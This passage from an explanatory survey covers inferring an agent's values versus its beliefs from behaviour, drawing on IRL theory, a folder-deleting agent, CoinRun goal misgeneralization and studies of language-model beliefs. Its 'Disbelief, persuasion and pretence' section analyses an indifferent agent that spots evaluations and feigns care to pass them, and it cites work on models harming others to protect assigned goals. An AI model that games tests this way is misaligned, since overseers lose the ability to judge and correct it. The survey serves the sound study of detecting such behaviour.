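Misjudging the dynamics can also reverse an inference. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where an agent that steps right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. The other directions work the same way. In their example, one agent gets 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. A second agent gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for sliding diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, stepping right earns the second agent an average of (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1, the same as the first, so the two behave identically.

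On firm ground, the first agent would go right and the second would go left. If an agent goes right while wrongly believing that the ground is slippery, an observer who assumes it knows the ground is firm will conclude that it likes going right. But if it is the second agent, it would go left as soon as it learned the ground was firm.

Even when the observer assumes the right planner, a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred values. At β = 2, an agent that values deleting at 0.01 deletes 50.5% of the time, and one that values it at −0.01 deletes 49.5% of the time. Neither cares much, so confusing them may do little harm. But an agent with β = 0.002 shows the same two rates when it values deleting at 10 and −10, so the same small error could make the observer mistake a strong preference for its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that no planner whose policy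 changes continuously with the reward, including softmax choice, can rule out such confusion.

### When the damage stays bounded

These theorems concern the worst case over all reward functions. Misjudging the agent may do less harm if the observer can rule some of them out. For example, if only one transition in the environment gives any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm in the weaker sense. But the observer then needs to be sure that it hasn't ruled out the true reward function.

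In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan also find that small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward has a limit, and the limit shrinks as the human model improves. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the probability of the observed behaviour falls steeply as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one.

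A single softmax choice between two options with β = 1 shows why steepness matters. If the agent picks one option 51% of the time instead of 50%, the inferred difference in value rises from 0 to 0.04. If it picks the option 99.99% of the time instead of 99.9%, the inferred difference rises from 6.9 to 9.2, although the behaviour has changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When the agent is almost certain to pick one option, a wide range of values predicts almost the same behaviour, so a small error in the human model can greatly change the inferred values.

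Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise these conditions in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, but in most problems many fit equally well. They don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds, and they measure error by the numerical distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders. The bound is useful when the observer is estimating a few weights and has checked that the data determine them, but it doesn't cover IRL in general.

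### How much a wrong assumption costs in practice

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with known rewards and biases to see what happens in ordinary cases. They created each bias by changing one part of the equation for the value of an action. For instance, changing the transition probabilities produces an optimist or an agent that overestimates its control over events, and shortening the horizon produces a myopic agent. They ran the agents in 20 random environments with ten states each, and an observer had to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates.

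An observer that wrongly assumed softmax choice could end up with less accurate probabilities than it started with. In a small grid, for example, a myopic agent goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer that assumes softmax choice takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias in the agent, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better than a softmax observer when it modelled a short planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse. These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a modest set of rewards, and an improvement on average doesn't guarantee anything about a particular agent.

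### Why irrational agents can reveal more

An observer who knows an agent's bias exactly can sometimes learn more from it than from an optimal agent. An optimal agent deletes a folder whenever deleting is worth more than keeping it, whether the difference is 0.1 or 3. A softmax agent with β = 1 deletes 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the frequency of its errors shows how strongly it prefers one option. Chan and colleagues prove that in some one-state problems the softmax policy identifies the reward completely, while the optimal policy reveals nothing about it. The observer has to know β to work out the difference in value, because the policy reveals only the product of the two.

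Systematic biases can be informative for a similar reason. In the grid, an optimal agent always takes a detour round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square offers 1 or nothing. A myopic agent goes to the nearer square if it offers 1, so an observer can tell from its path whether that square holds a reward.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task in which they varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The driver had to merge between two other cars, and the observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. The last column converts the observer's average score into a typical probability assigned to the true reward, which would be 25% if the observer were guessing.

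| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained (natural log units) | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 25% |

A driver planning seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions. With a horizon of three or five steps, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged. The observer could therefore learn whether the driver cared a lot about speed, which is about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question, or 0.693 nats.

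In the random environments, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the biased agent revealed more than an optimal agent. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But all their agents were simulated and had only one bias each, whereas real people have several. An observer who misidentifies those biases loses the benefit and may do worse than by making no inference at all.

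### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so an observer might try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

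An observer who assumes nothing can pair any planner with any values, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal. In the version with known rewards, a neural network learned to imitate the agent's planning from 7,000 tasks, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the version with a near-optimal agent, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusted its planner and its estimate of the rewards together.

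They tested both versions on 12 types of simulated agent in grids of 196 squares. The agents included myopic, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, with and without softmax noise. The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The average was 67.0% for networks trained to assume optimal behaviour and 79.7% for networks trained to assume softmax choice. Learning the bias raised it to 89.5% when some rewards were known and 86.4% when none were.

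The gain over softmax was therefore only about 7 to 10 percentage points, partly because the networks were poor planners. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%, so giving up exact planning lowered the score by about 11 points. The exact algorithm wrongly assumed that biased agents were optimal, but it still earned at least 96% with most of those that were noise-free, because an agent that reaches the best square reveals that square's location. It did much worse with noisy agents, earning only 8.7% with a softmax version of the optimal agent.

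Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted an optimal agent's moves after they had rearranged the walls:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| The same network, first trained to imitate an optimal agent | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network that learned the planner from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
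| Exact planning algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The most accurate predictor inferred nearly useless rewards, and the least accurate one inferred the best rewards. The exact algorithm's accuracy is low partly because several moves are often equally good. Steinhardt and Evans described this danger, and here it persisted even when the researchers tested predictions in new environments.

Shah and colleagues concluded that observers need a compromise between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. Some later methods make such a compromise. For example, Jacob and colleagues inferred agents' search budgets, and Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated their planning depths. Kim and colleagues inferred fairly similar rewards whether they modelled the agents' foresight as limited or unlimited, which suggests that a wrong assumption isn't always disastrous. But they didn't know what the pedestrians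 and drivers they studied wanted, so the agreement doesn't show that either set of rewards was right.

### Checking the assumption

An observer can start by fitting several models of rationality to the same behaviour and seeing which conclusions change. In Anderson and colleagues' tennis study, for example, assuming that servers planned for the whole game made them look too pessimistic, but assuming that they planned for the current point did not.

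The observer should also look for patterns in a model's errors, or residuals. For example, the short-sighted agent values the photographs at 10 but deletes the folder 18% of the time when the chain of consequences has one link, 43% with three links and 79% with ten. If an observer sees equal numbers of choices at each length and assumes softmax choice with β = 2 and full knowledge of the consequences, the best fit is a deletion rate of 47% at every length, which implies that the agent values the photographs at only 1.07.

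The mistake is visible in the residuals. The agent deletes 29 percentage points less often than predicted with the shortest chain and 32 points more often with the longest. With 50 observations of each length, chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 points. A model that assumes the agent's search is limited removes the pattern and recovers the agent's concern for the photographs.

An observer's predictions can be accurate on average but wrong where it matters. The observer who thinks the student enjoys revising is wrong only on the day of the exam, one day in a hundred. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the agent's values and concentrating on those. A sudden rise in the estimated noise is another warning sign, as when the observer decided that Alice had been choosing almost at random for nine days.

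A model that leaves no residuals can also be wrong, because other models may fit just as well. The observer should therefore report the full range of explanations that fit. Suppose an agent deletes folders 73% of the time, freeing the space is worth 1 to it, and the observer knows only that β is between 1.5 and 4. The expected loss (1 − q)L is then between 0.33 and 0.75. If q could be anything from 0 to 0.95, L could be anything from 0.33 to 15. That range includes agents that would knowingly delete the only copy and agents that would never want to. But if other evidence shows that q was at least 0.8, L must be at least 1.67, which is more than the space is worth, and the operator can attribute the deletions to ignorance without knowing β more precisely.

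## Which tests separate ignorance from misaligned values?

An observer who only watches cannot distinguish the agent that thought the photographs had a backup from the agent that hardly cared about them, because both delete the folder 73% of the time. An observer who can intervene has better options, the simplest of which is to tell the agent that there is no backup and see what it does next.

Suppose an operator tells the agent that a folder has no backup, and the agent believes it. With β = 2 and the same values as before, the three agents behave as follows:

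| Agent | Deletes before the message | Deletes after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant (q = 0.95, L = 10) | 73.1% | about 1 time in 65 million |
| Indifferent (q = 0, L = 0.5) | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Short-sighted (q = 0, L = 10, ignores the loss) | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Assume that ignorance and indifference are equally likely at first. An ignorant agent would now almost certainly leave the folder alone, while an indifferent agent would do so with probability 0.269. If the agent leaves the folder alone once, the probability of ignorance rises to 1 / (1 + 0.269) = 0.79. If it does so three times, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.269³) = 0.98. A single deletion practically rules out ignorance.

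The figure of 0.98 depends on the refusals being independent. An agent that sees three similar folders in one session may make one decision and repeat it, so the operator should vary the folders and spread them across sessions.

If the agent might also be short-sighted, a deletion is less conclusive. When all three agents start out equally likely, a deletion leaves the probability of indifference at 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.881) = 0.45 and that of short-sightedness at 0.55. The operator then needs to make the agent consider the consequences, for example by asking it to write down what will happen to the files before it acts. If this always works, the short-sighted agent sees that deleting is worth −9 and refuses. A refusal therefore raises the probability of short-sightedness to 0.82, while another deletion shows that the agent is indifferent. If the request works only four times in five, another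 deletion raises the probability of indifference to just over 0.75.

The operator should send the message and the request separately. If they arrived together, the ignorant agent and the short-sighted agent would both stop, and the operator would not know whether to supply more facts or more time to think.

### Informing human employers

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, ran an informing test on people. They gave 589 "workers" a test of 50 maths questions. Then 577 "employers" each looked at 20 workers' profiles, which gave nationality, gender, age and details such as a favourite film, but not the test scores. Employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, and earned one cent for every question a hired worker had answered correctly.

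Employers offered Indian workers 32.85 cents on average and American workers 30.71 cents, a gap of 2.14 cents, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. When Bohren and colleagues asked employers what scores they expected, the employers predicted that Indians would score 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the gap. An observer who assumed that employers knew the real scores would instead conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans.

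The researchers then told employers the true average for each group and showed them ten more profiles. The gap in offers between Indians and Americans fell by half, to 1.07 cents. In an analysis comparing each employer's later offers with their earlier ones, it fell from 1.99 cents to 0.36. Employers had offered men about 1 cent more than women, but men had outscored women by more than 3 points, and the gender gap in offers instead widened by 0.64 cents (significant only at the 10% level). We would expect this if employers were acting on their beliefs, and it also shows that correcting a belief does not always make treatment more equal.

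The remaining nationality gap could come from prejudice or from employers not fully believing the figures. Bohren and colleagues did not ask about beliefs a second time. They also acknowledge that some employers may have changed their offers because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

An informing test can identify values without identifying which belief was false. Bohren and colleagues prove this for employers who see varying amounts of evidence, such as one customer review or five. The employers' decisions reveal their preferences, but not whether they misjudged a group's average, its spread or the reliability of the reviews. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind as the original. If the observer adds exam results to education histories, an employer may think that exams are more informative about one group than the other, and the observer again can't separate the employer's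 beliefs from its preferences.

The same thing can happen with the deleted folder. The message "these are the only copies, and deleting will erase them for good" corrects a false belief about the backup and another about the delete command. If the agent then refused to delete the folder, that would show that it cared about the photographs, but not which of the two mistakes it had made.

### Information that may be wrong

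Operators can rarely offer certainty, but even unreliable information helps if everyone knows how unreliable it is. Suppose a checking program issues a warning for 90% of the folders that have no backup and for 10% of those that do, and the agent knows these rates. Let n = 1 − q be the probability the agent first gives to there being no backup. After a warning, by Bayes' rule, it becomes

n′ = 0.9n / (0.9n + 0.1(1 − n))

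All the agents in the next table have (1 − q)L = 0.5, so they behave identically until the warning arrives.

| Belief in a backup (q) | Loss (L) | Deletes without a warning | Deletes after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 73% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |

Because nL = 0.5 for every agent, the expected loss after a warning is 0.45 / (0.1 + 0.8n). The observer can work out this loss from the new deletion rate, solve for n, and then find L by dividing 0.5 by n.

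Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves a more general result, which holds even if the value of an outcome varies with the state of the world. That variation stopped an observer from inferring the paralysed man's prospects from his wife's bets. In Lu's theorem, the observer can infer both an agent's beliefs and its utilities from how often it makes each choice under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If the observer knows how the information relates to the truth, as with the checking program, one level is enough.

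UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* illustrates the method with a manager who rejects applicants from a minority group. The manager may think they are unqualified or may not want to work with them. If the firm introduces job tests, the manager's decisions should follow the applicants' real ability more closely, and the size and direction of the change depend on which explanation is right. Better diagnostic equipment could help show whether a doctor prescribes a drug because it works or because the manufacturer pays.

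The method assumes that information changes beliefs but not tastes. It also needs a lot of data. Tsakas calls it very promising but points out that the observer has to estimate choice frequencies under different kinds of information. An observer can practically do this for a manager who sees thousands of applicants, or for software that an operator can run thousands of times, but not for a person who does something harmful once.

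### Changing what actions lead to

An observer can also change the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on some of the paths. If the observer moves the walls and the agent still goes out of its way to visit y, it must value y. In another maze, the agent might choose y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which indicates the relative value of the two squares.

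Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because more experiments can remove it. They contrast it with representational ambiguity, which comes from the choice of units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment, so an observer can safely ignore the difference.

If the observer can set the dynamics freely, Amin and Singh's procedure measures the reward of every state. The observer first finds the best state with a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1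 − α. The observer adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the lowest to the highest. The observer can test all the states at once, so about 20 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the full range.

Most observers have less control than this, so Amin and Singh also give a method for choosing from a limited set of environments. It picks the one expected to rule out the most reward functions, and they prove that it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

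For softmax agents, two environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that any reward explaining a policy differs from the true one by a potential, as in reward shaping. A wrong reward that explained the policies in two environments would need a potential for each, h and k, such that for every state and action

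h(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) = k(s) − γ′ Σ p′(s′ | s, a) k(s′)

Here γ and p describe one environment, and γ′ and p′ describe the other. If the environments differ enough that h or k must be the same in every state, the reward can differ from the true one only by a constant.

The students again choose whether to take a course with a cost c now and a benefit b a year later. With β = 1 and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a take-up of 73% means that 0.9b − c = 1. A benefit of 10 and a cost of 8 fit this, and so do a benefit of 100 and a cost of 89. If the college postpones the benefit by another year, the course is worth 0.1 in the first case, and 52% of students still take it. In the second case it is worth −8, and almost nobody takes it.

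The two environments also need to differ enough for b to be estimated accurately. Postponing the benefit by a year lowers the value of the course by 0.09b, so an error of 0.1 in measuring that drop causes an error of about 1 in b. If the delay is only a month, the same measurement error causes an error of about 13 in b. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning about estimating the reward from real data.

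The students must also know about the change. If nobody tells them about the delay, 73% will keep taking the course. An observer who assumes they know will conclude that the benefit is worth nothing to them and that they enjoy the course for its own sake. Changing the environment can therefore identify an agent's values only if the observer knows what the agent believes about the new environment. Lu's method also infers the beliefs, but it has to assume that the values stay fixed.

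| Result | What it identifies | What the observer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Rewards, apart from their units | The agent plans optimally and knows the dynamics; the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor |
| Cao and colleagues | Rewards, apart from an added constant | The agent makes softmax choices with a known β; its rewards are the same in both environments; the dynamics and discount factors are known |
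| Lu | Beliefs and utilities | The agent updates by Bayes' rule; information does not change its tastes; either one source is more informative or the observer knows how reliable the source is |

### Checking, stakes and repair

Sometimes an agent's own use of information is revealing. Suppose the folder agent can look up whether a backup exists before it decides. If it would otherwise delete the folder, and L is above 1, looking is worth

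(1 − q)(L − 1)

since the answer matters only when there is no backup, and then saves the agent a net loss of L − 1. For the ignorant agent this is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. An agent with L below 1 would delete the folder whatever the answer was, so looking is worth nothing to it.

Deleting the folder without looking is only weak evidence of indifference. At β = 2, if looking carries a penalty of 0.05, the ignorant agent deletes without looking 28% of the time and the indifferent agent 44% of the time. Seeing this happen therefore raises the probability of indifference from 50% to only 61%. An agent that is 99.9% sure of a backup would gain just 0.009 by looking, so it has good reason not to look even if it values the photographs highly.

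Checking for backups doesn't prove good intentions either. A vandal who wanted to destroy files that couldn't be recovered would also want to know which folders had backups. The observer needs to see what the agent does with the answer.

Raising the stakes doesn't separate ignorance from indifference on its own. If the folder holds three times as many photographs, and L triples for both agents, each agent's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and both delete 27% of the time. The short-sighted agent still deletes 88% of the time, so the test does identify an agent that ignores the loss altogether.

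Stakes are more useful when the observer also controls the probability, as in Amin and Singh's gambles. If the agent accepts that a folder has a 50% chance of being the only copy, deleting it is worth 1 − 0.5L. An agent with L = 10 deletes about 3 times in 10,000, and one with L = 0.5 deletes 82% of the time.

The observer can also watch whether the agent repairs the damage after learning what it has done. Suppose a recovery tool can restore the photographs to another disk, but the agent incurs a penalty of 2 for using it. The careful agent, with L = 10, gains 8 by using the tool and almost always does. The indifferent agent would lose 1.5 and uses it only 5% of the time, so one repair raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to 95%. A repair would be weaker evidence if the penalty were 0.1, because the indifferent agent would then also repair the damage 69% of the time.

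The short-sighted agent would probably make the repair too, because it can now see the loss without foresight. Repair is good evidence that the agent cares about the loss, but it doesn't show whether the original fault was a false belief or poor planning. The test also works only when someone can undo the harm.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A video game experiment shows how hard it can be to apply these tests to an agent that nobody can talk to. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

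The agent may have wanted to reach the end, or it may have wanted the coin and expected to find it there. Langosco and colleagues treat the agent as pursuing the wrong goal, but they also write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which would be a kind of ignorance.

If the agent wanted the coin and was only wrong about its location, seeing it elsewhere should have corrected the mistake, just as the hungry student turned back when he saw which truck was behind the building. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found a level where the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. Over 50,000 levels, it collected the coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a program that moved right and jumped at random. They think the small difference came from the agent's skill at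 avoiding monsters and getting past obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. An agent that expected the coin in its usual place should have stopped there, so the result suggests that this agent was trying to move right rather than reach a particular spot.

The network also had a part called the critic, which estimated future reward and helped guide training. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. If we treat these estimates as a belief, the belief was false, because only the coin gave reward. But this belief doesn't explain what the agent did, because the agent ran straight through the place with the highest estimates.

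An observer could still say that the agent wanted coins but failed to recognise them away from the wall. That would explain why it didn't turn back, but not why it ran on through the wall. The supposed desire also explains little about the agent's route, since seeing a coin in the new levels never seems to have affected it. "It wanted to go right" is the better explanation, though a network that only reacts to the current image may not have beliefs and values distinct enough for the question to have a definite answer.

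Retraining doesn't settle whether an agent failed from ignorance or misaligned values. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably if the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough. But training adjusts the whole network, so retraining could have changed what the agent wanted, what it recognised, or both.

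Armstrong and colleagues used a different remedy, which treats the agent's goal as an open question. Their program identified two rewards that fitted the training levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at a typical image for each and choose the correct reward. After that one choice and some further training, the agent collected the coin 71.7% of the time, and it went back for the coin in the level where the original agent had stayed at the wall.

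### Disbelief, persuasion and pretence

An informing test assumes that the agent believes the message. Suppose the ignorant agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it would receive the same message even if a backup existed. The message then lowers its confidence that a backup exists only from 95% to about 90%, and it still deletes the folder 52% of the time. Starting from even odds, a deletion raises the probability that the agent is indifferent to only 58%, but an observer who assumed that the agent believed the message would be almost certain that it was indifferent.

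The operator can check whether the agent disbelieves the message by sending a similar one about a file the agent needs for its own task. If the agent deletes that file too, it probably doesn't trust the source. Operators can also cause this distrust. If an operator secretly keeps a copy of every test folder to avoid losing anything, the messages are false, and an agent that discovers this has a reason to ignore the next one.

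*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an earlier version of Tsakas's paper, uses doubts like these by making the reliability of a piece of evidence the second fact that the observer offers bets on.

A message can also affect more than beliefs. An agent that reads "this folder has no backup" may take it as a request to leave the folder alone, and obey without caring about the photographs. To check for this, the operator can sometimes tell the agent, truthfully, that a folder does have a backup. Both the careful agent and the indifferent agent should then delete 88% of the time, because deleting is worth 1 to each. An agent that treats any message about backups as a warning will delete less often.

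How the agent learns a fact may also matter. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) keeps a conflict the same and varies how a language model discovers the facts behind it. In the folder case, the operator could compare what the agent does after a direct message with what it does after finding the entry in the backup index itself. If the agent spares the folder only after the direct message, it may be responding to the operator rather than to the fact.

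The most serious difficulty arises when an indifferent agent knows that someone is assessing it. It can behave just as a careful agent would after learning the truth, so that its earlier deletion looks like an honest mistake. Let m be the probability that an indifferent agent would recognise the whole series of tests and refuse every time. From even odds, the probability of ignorance after k refusals is

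1 / (1 + m + (1 − m) × 0.269^k)

With m = 0, three refusals give 0.98, as before. With m = 0.9, they give only 0.53, and further refusals cannot raise it above 1 / 1.9, which also rounds to 0.53. To learn more, the operator has to lower m, for example by placing the folders in the agent's ordinary work, where it has no reason to suspect a test. A deletion is still informative in either case if the agent believed the message and had thought through the consequences, because an agent pretending to be careful would not have deleted the folder.

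## Do language models have beliefs and preferences that can be measured?

Every test that separates an ignorant agent from an indifferent one requires the agent's beliefs and values to be stable enough to influence more than one choice. Telling an agent that a folder of photographs has no backup helps an observer distinguish the two only if the agent cares about the photographs as much after the message as it did before. Such stability is a reasonable assumption about a tennis player or a hungry student, but less obviously so about a language model, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what the model does. If the wording mattered enough, explaining one answer by saying the model "thought there was a backup" would not help predict its next answer.

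### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They studied nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model saw 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, it read a patient's details, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and the unknown fact was whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about two conditions in a social science experiment and had to judge which produced the higher average result.

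Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In one of these, the model chose its own standard for deciding, and the other 12 specified one. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, to accept or decline a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if not, or to treat a missed case as 4 times as bad as a needless screening. An agent that maximises expected value would make the same decision in all three.

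The observer assumes that the model has one degree of belief z for each case, between 0 and 1, and that its decisions follow a logit rule:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b × log [z / (1 − z)]

The numbers a and b are fitted separately for each question, and b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, with a = 2.77 and b = 2, a model accepts the bet 16% of the time when z is 10%, half the time when z is 20%, and 75% of the time when z is 30%. The model's stated probabilities scatter around z, which fixes the scale of z.

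These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rule linking the number to the answers were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible rule and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They fitted the rule on some cases and tested it on others. For each test case, the observer inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the observer ranked in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. For the most capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

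The inferred beliefs also predicted new kinds of decisions. For example, the observer could learn how a model responded to thresholds and costs and then predict which bets it would accept, or learn from two domains and predict decisions in the third. These predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This makes it harder to dismiss z as just a summary of how ill a patient sounds, because the same number predicted how the decisions would change with the odds.

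An observer may not need 16 questions. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It was a noticeably poorer summary for weaker models.

### Borrowed payoffs

A decision can reveal a belief in this experiment because the instructions supply the values. In the deleted-folder example, the agent's choice depends only on (1 − q)L, so the observer can't separate its belief q from its concern L. But if an experimenter instructs a model to treat losing an only copy as 10 times as bad as freeing the space is good, deleting is worthwhile only if the model puts the chance of a backup above 90%. If the instructed loss is only 5 times as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. A model that deletes at 5 but not at 10 must therefore put the chance between 80% and 90%, as long as it has adopted the instructed values.

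Smolin and Wilder checked whether models followed their instructions by finding the value of z at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this value was close to the instructed threshold in all three framings. Weaker models' thresholds were further from the instructed ones and depended on the framing. These models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about costs. Smolin and Wilder point out that this may not be irrational, since an agent that dislikes risk would also hesitate to bet.

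When a model's decisions don't match its stated probabilities, either its beliefs or its values could explain the mismatch. Suppose a model accepts a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1 whenever it states a probability of winning above 11%, though the threshold should be 20%. Two explanations predict the same choices. The model may be stating only half the odds it acts on (1 to 8 instead of 1 to 4), or it may be stating its belief accurately but treating the gain as worth 8 points instead of 4.

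The close match for the strongest models suggests that they neither misstated their beliefs nor altered the payoffs they were given. But this result covers only a model's beliefs when someone has told it what to value, and doesn't show what the model would value without those instructions. An operator whose agent has just deleted some photographs usually has no instructed payoffs to work with.

### When decisions contain more than the stated belief

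In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any near-rational agent could hold the probabilities a model states and still make the model's decisions. They did not assume any particular payoffs. A near-rational agent favours actions with higher expected utility but may choose partly at random, as in softmax choice.

One test is whether a model's stated probability includes all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model states a 10% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If 6 of those 20 have the disease and only 4 of the other 80 do, the diagnoses contain information missing from the stated probabilities. A near-rational agent that really believed the chance was 10% for every patient could not have produced this pattern, whatever its utilities.

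The other test is whether beliefs guide actions. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. The observer doesn't need to know these actions in advance, only that some consistent set of utilities would make the shifts go in the right direction. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave the same way (allowing for a technical relaxation of how its choices vary).

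The tests covered GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model stated probabilities and made diagnoses for 200 patients, five times each, in each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The probability and the diagnosis came from separate conversations, so a model could not adjust one to fit the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

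All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the models' decisions always contained some information that their stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, and for two of those other models the improvement was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and six were consistent with a weaker version in which beliefs sometimes make no difference. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly moved the wrong way.

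Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the first test that used the belief inferred from all 16 answers instead of one stated probability. For the most capable models, the leftover information was below 5% relative to how common the outcome was. Their test is easier to pass because the decisions had helped determine the inferred belief.

In the first test, Yamin and colleagues assume that an agent's utility depends only on its action and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease more often in older patients than its stated probabilities would justify. It may assign these patients a higher probability of illness than it states, or it may treat a missed diagnosis as worse in an older patient. The test attributes the difference to belief. Yamin and colleagues chose this restriction because without it any behaviour would be consistent with some utility function, and they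 acknowledge that no observation distinguishes the two explanations.

Passing also doesn't prove honesty. A sufficiently capable agent could state false beliefs and make decisions that matched them.

### Beliefs that change between runs

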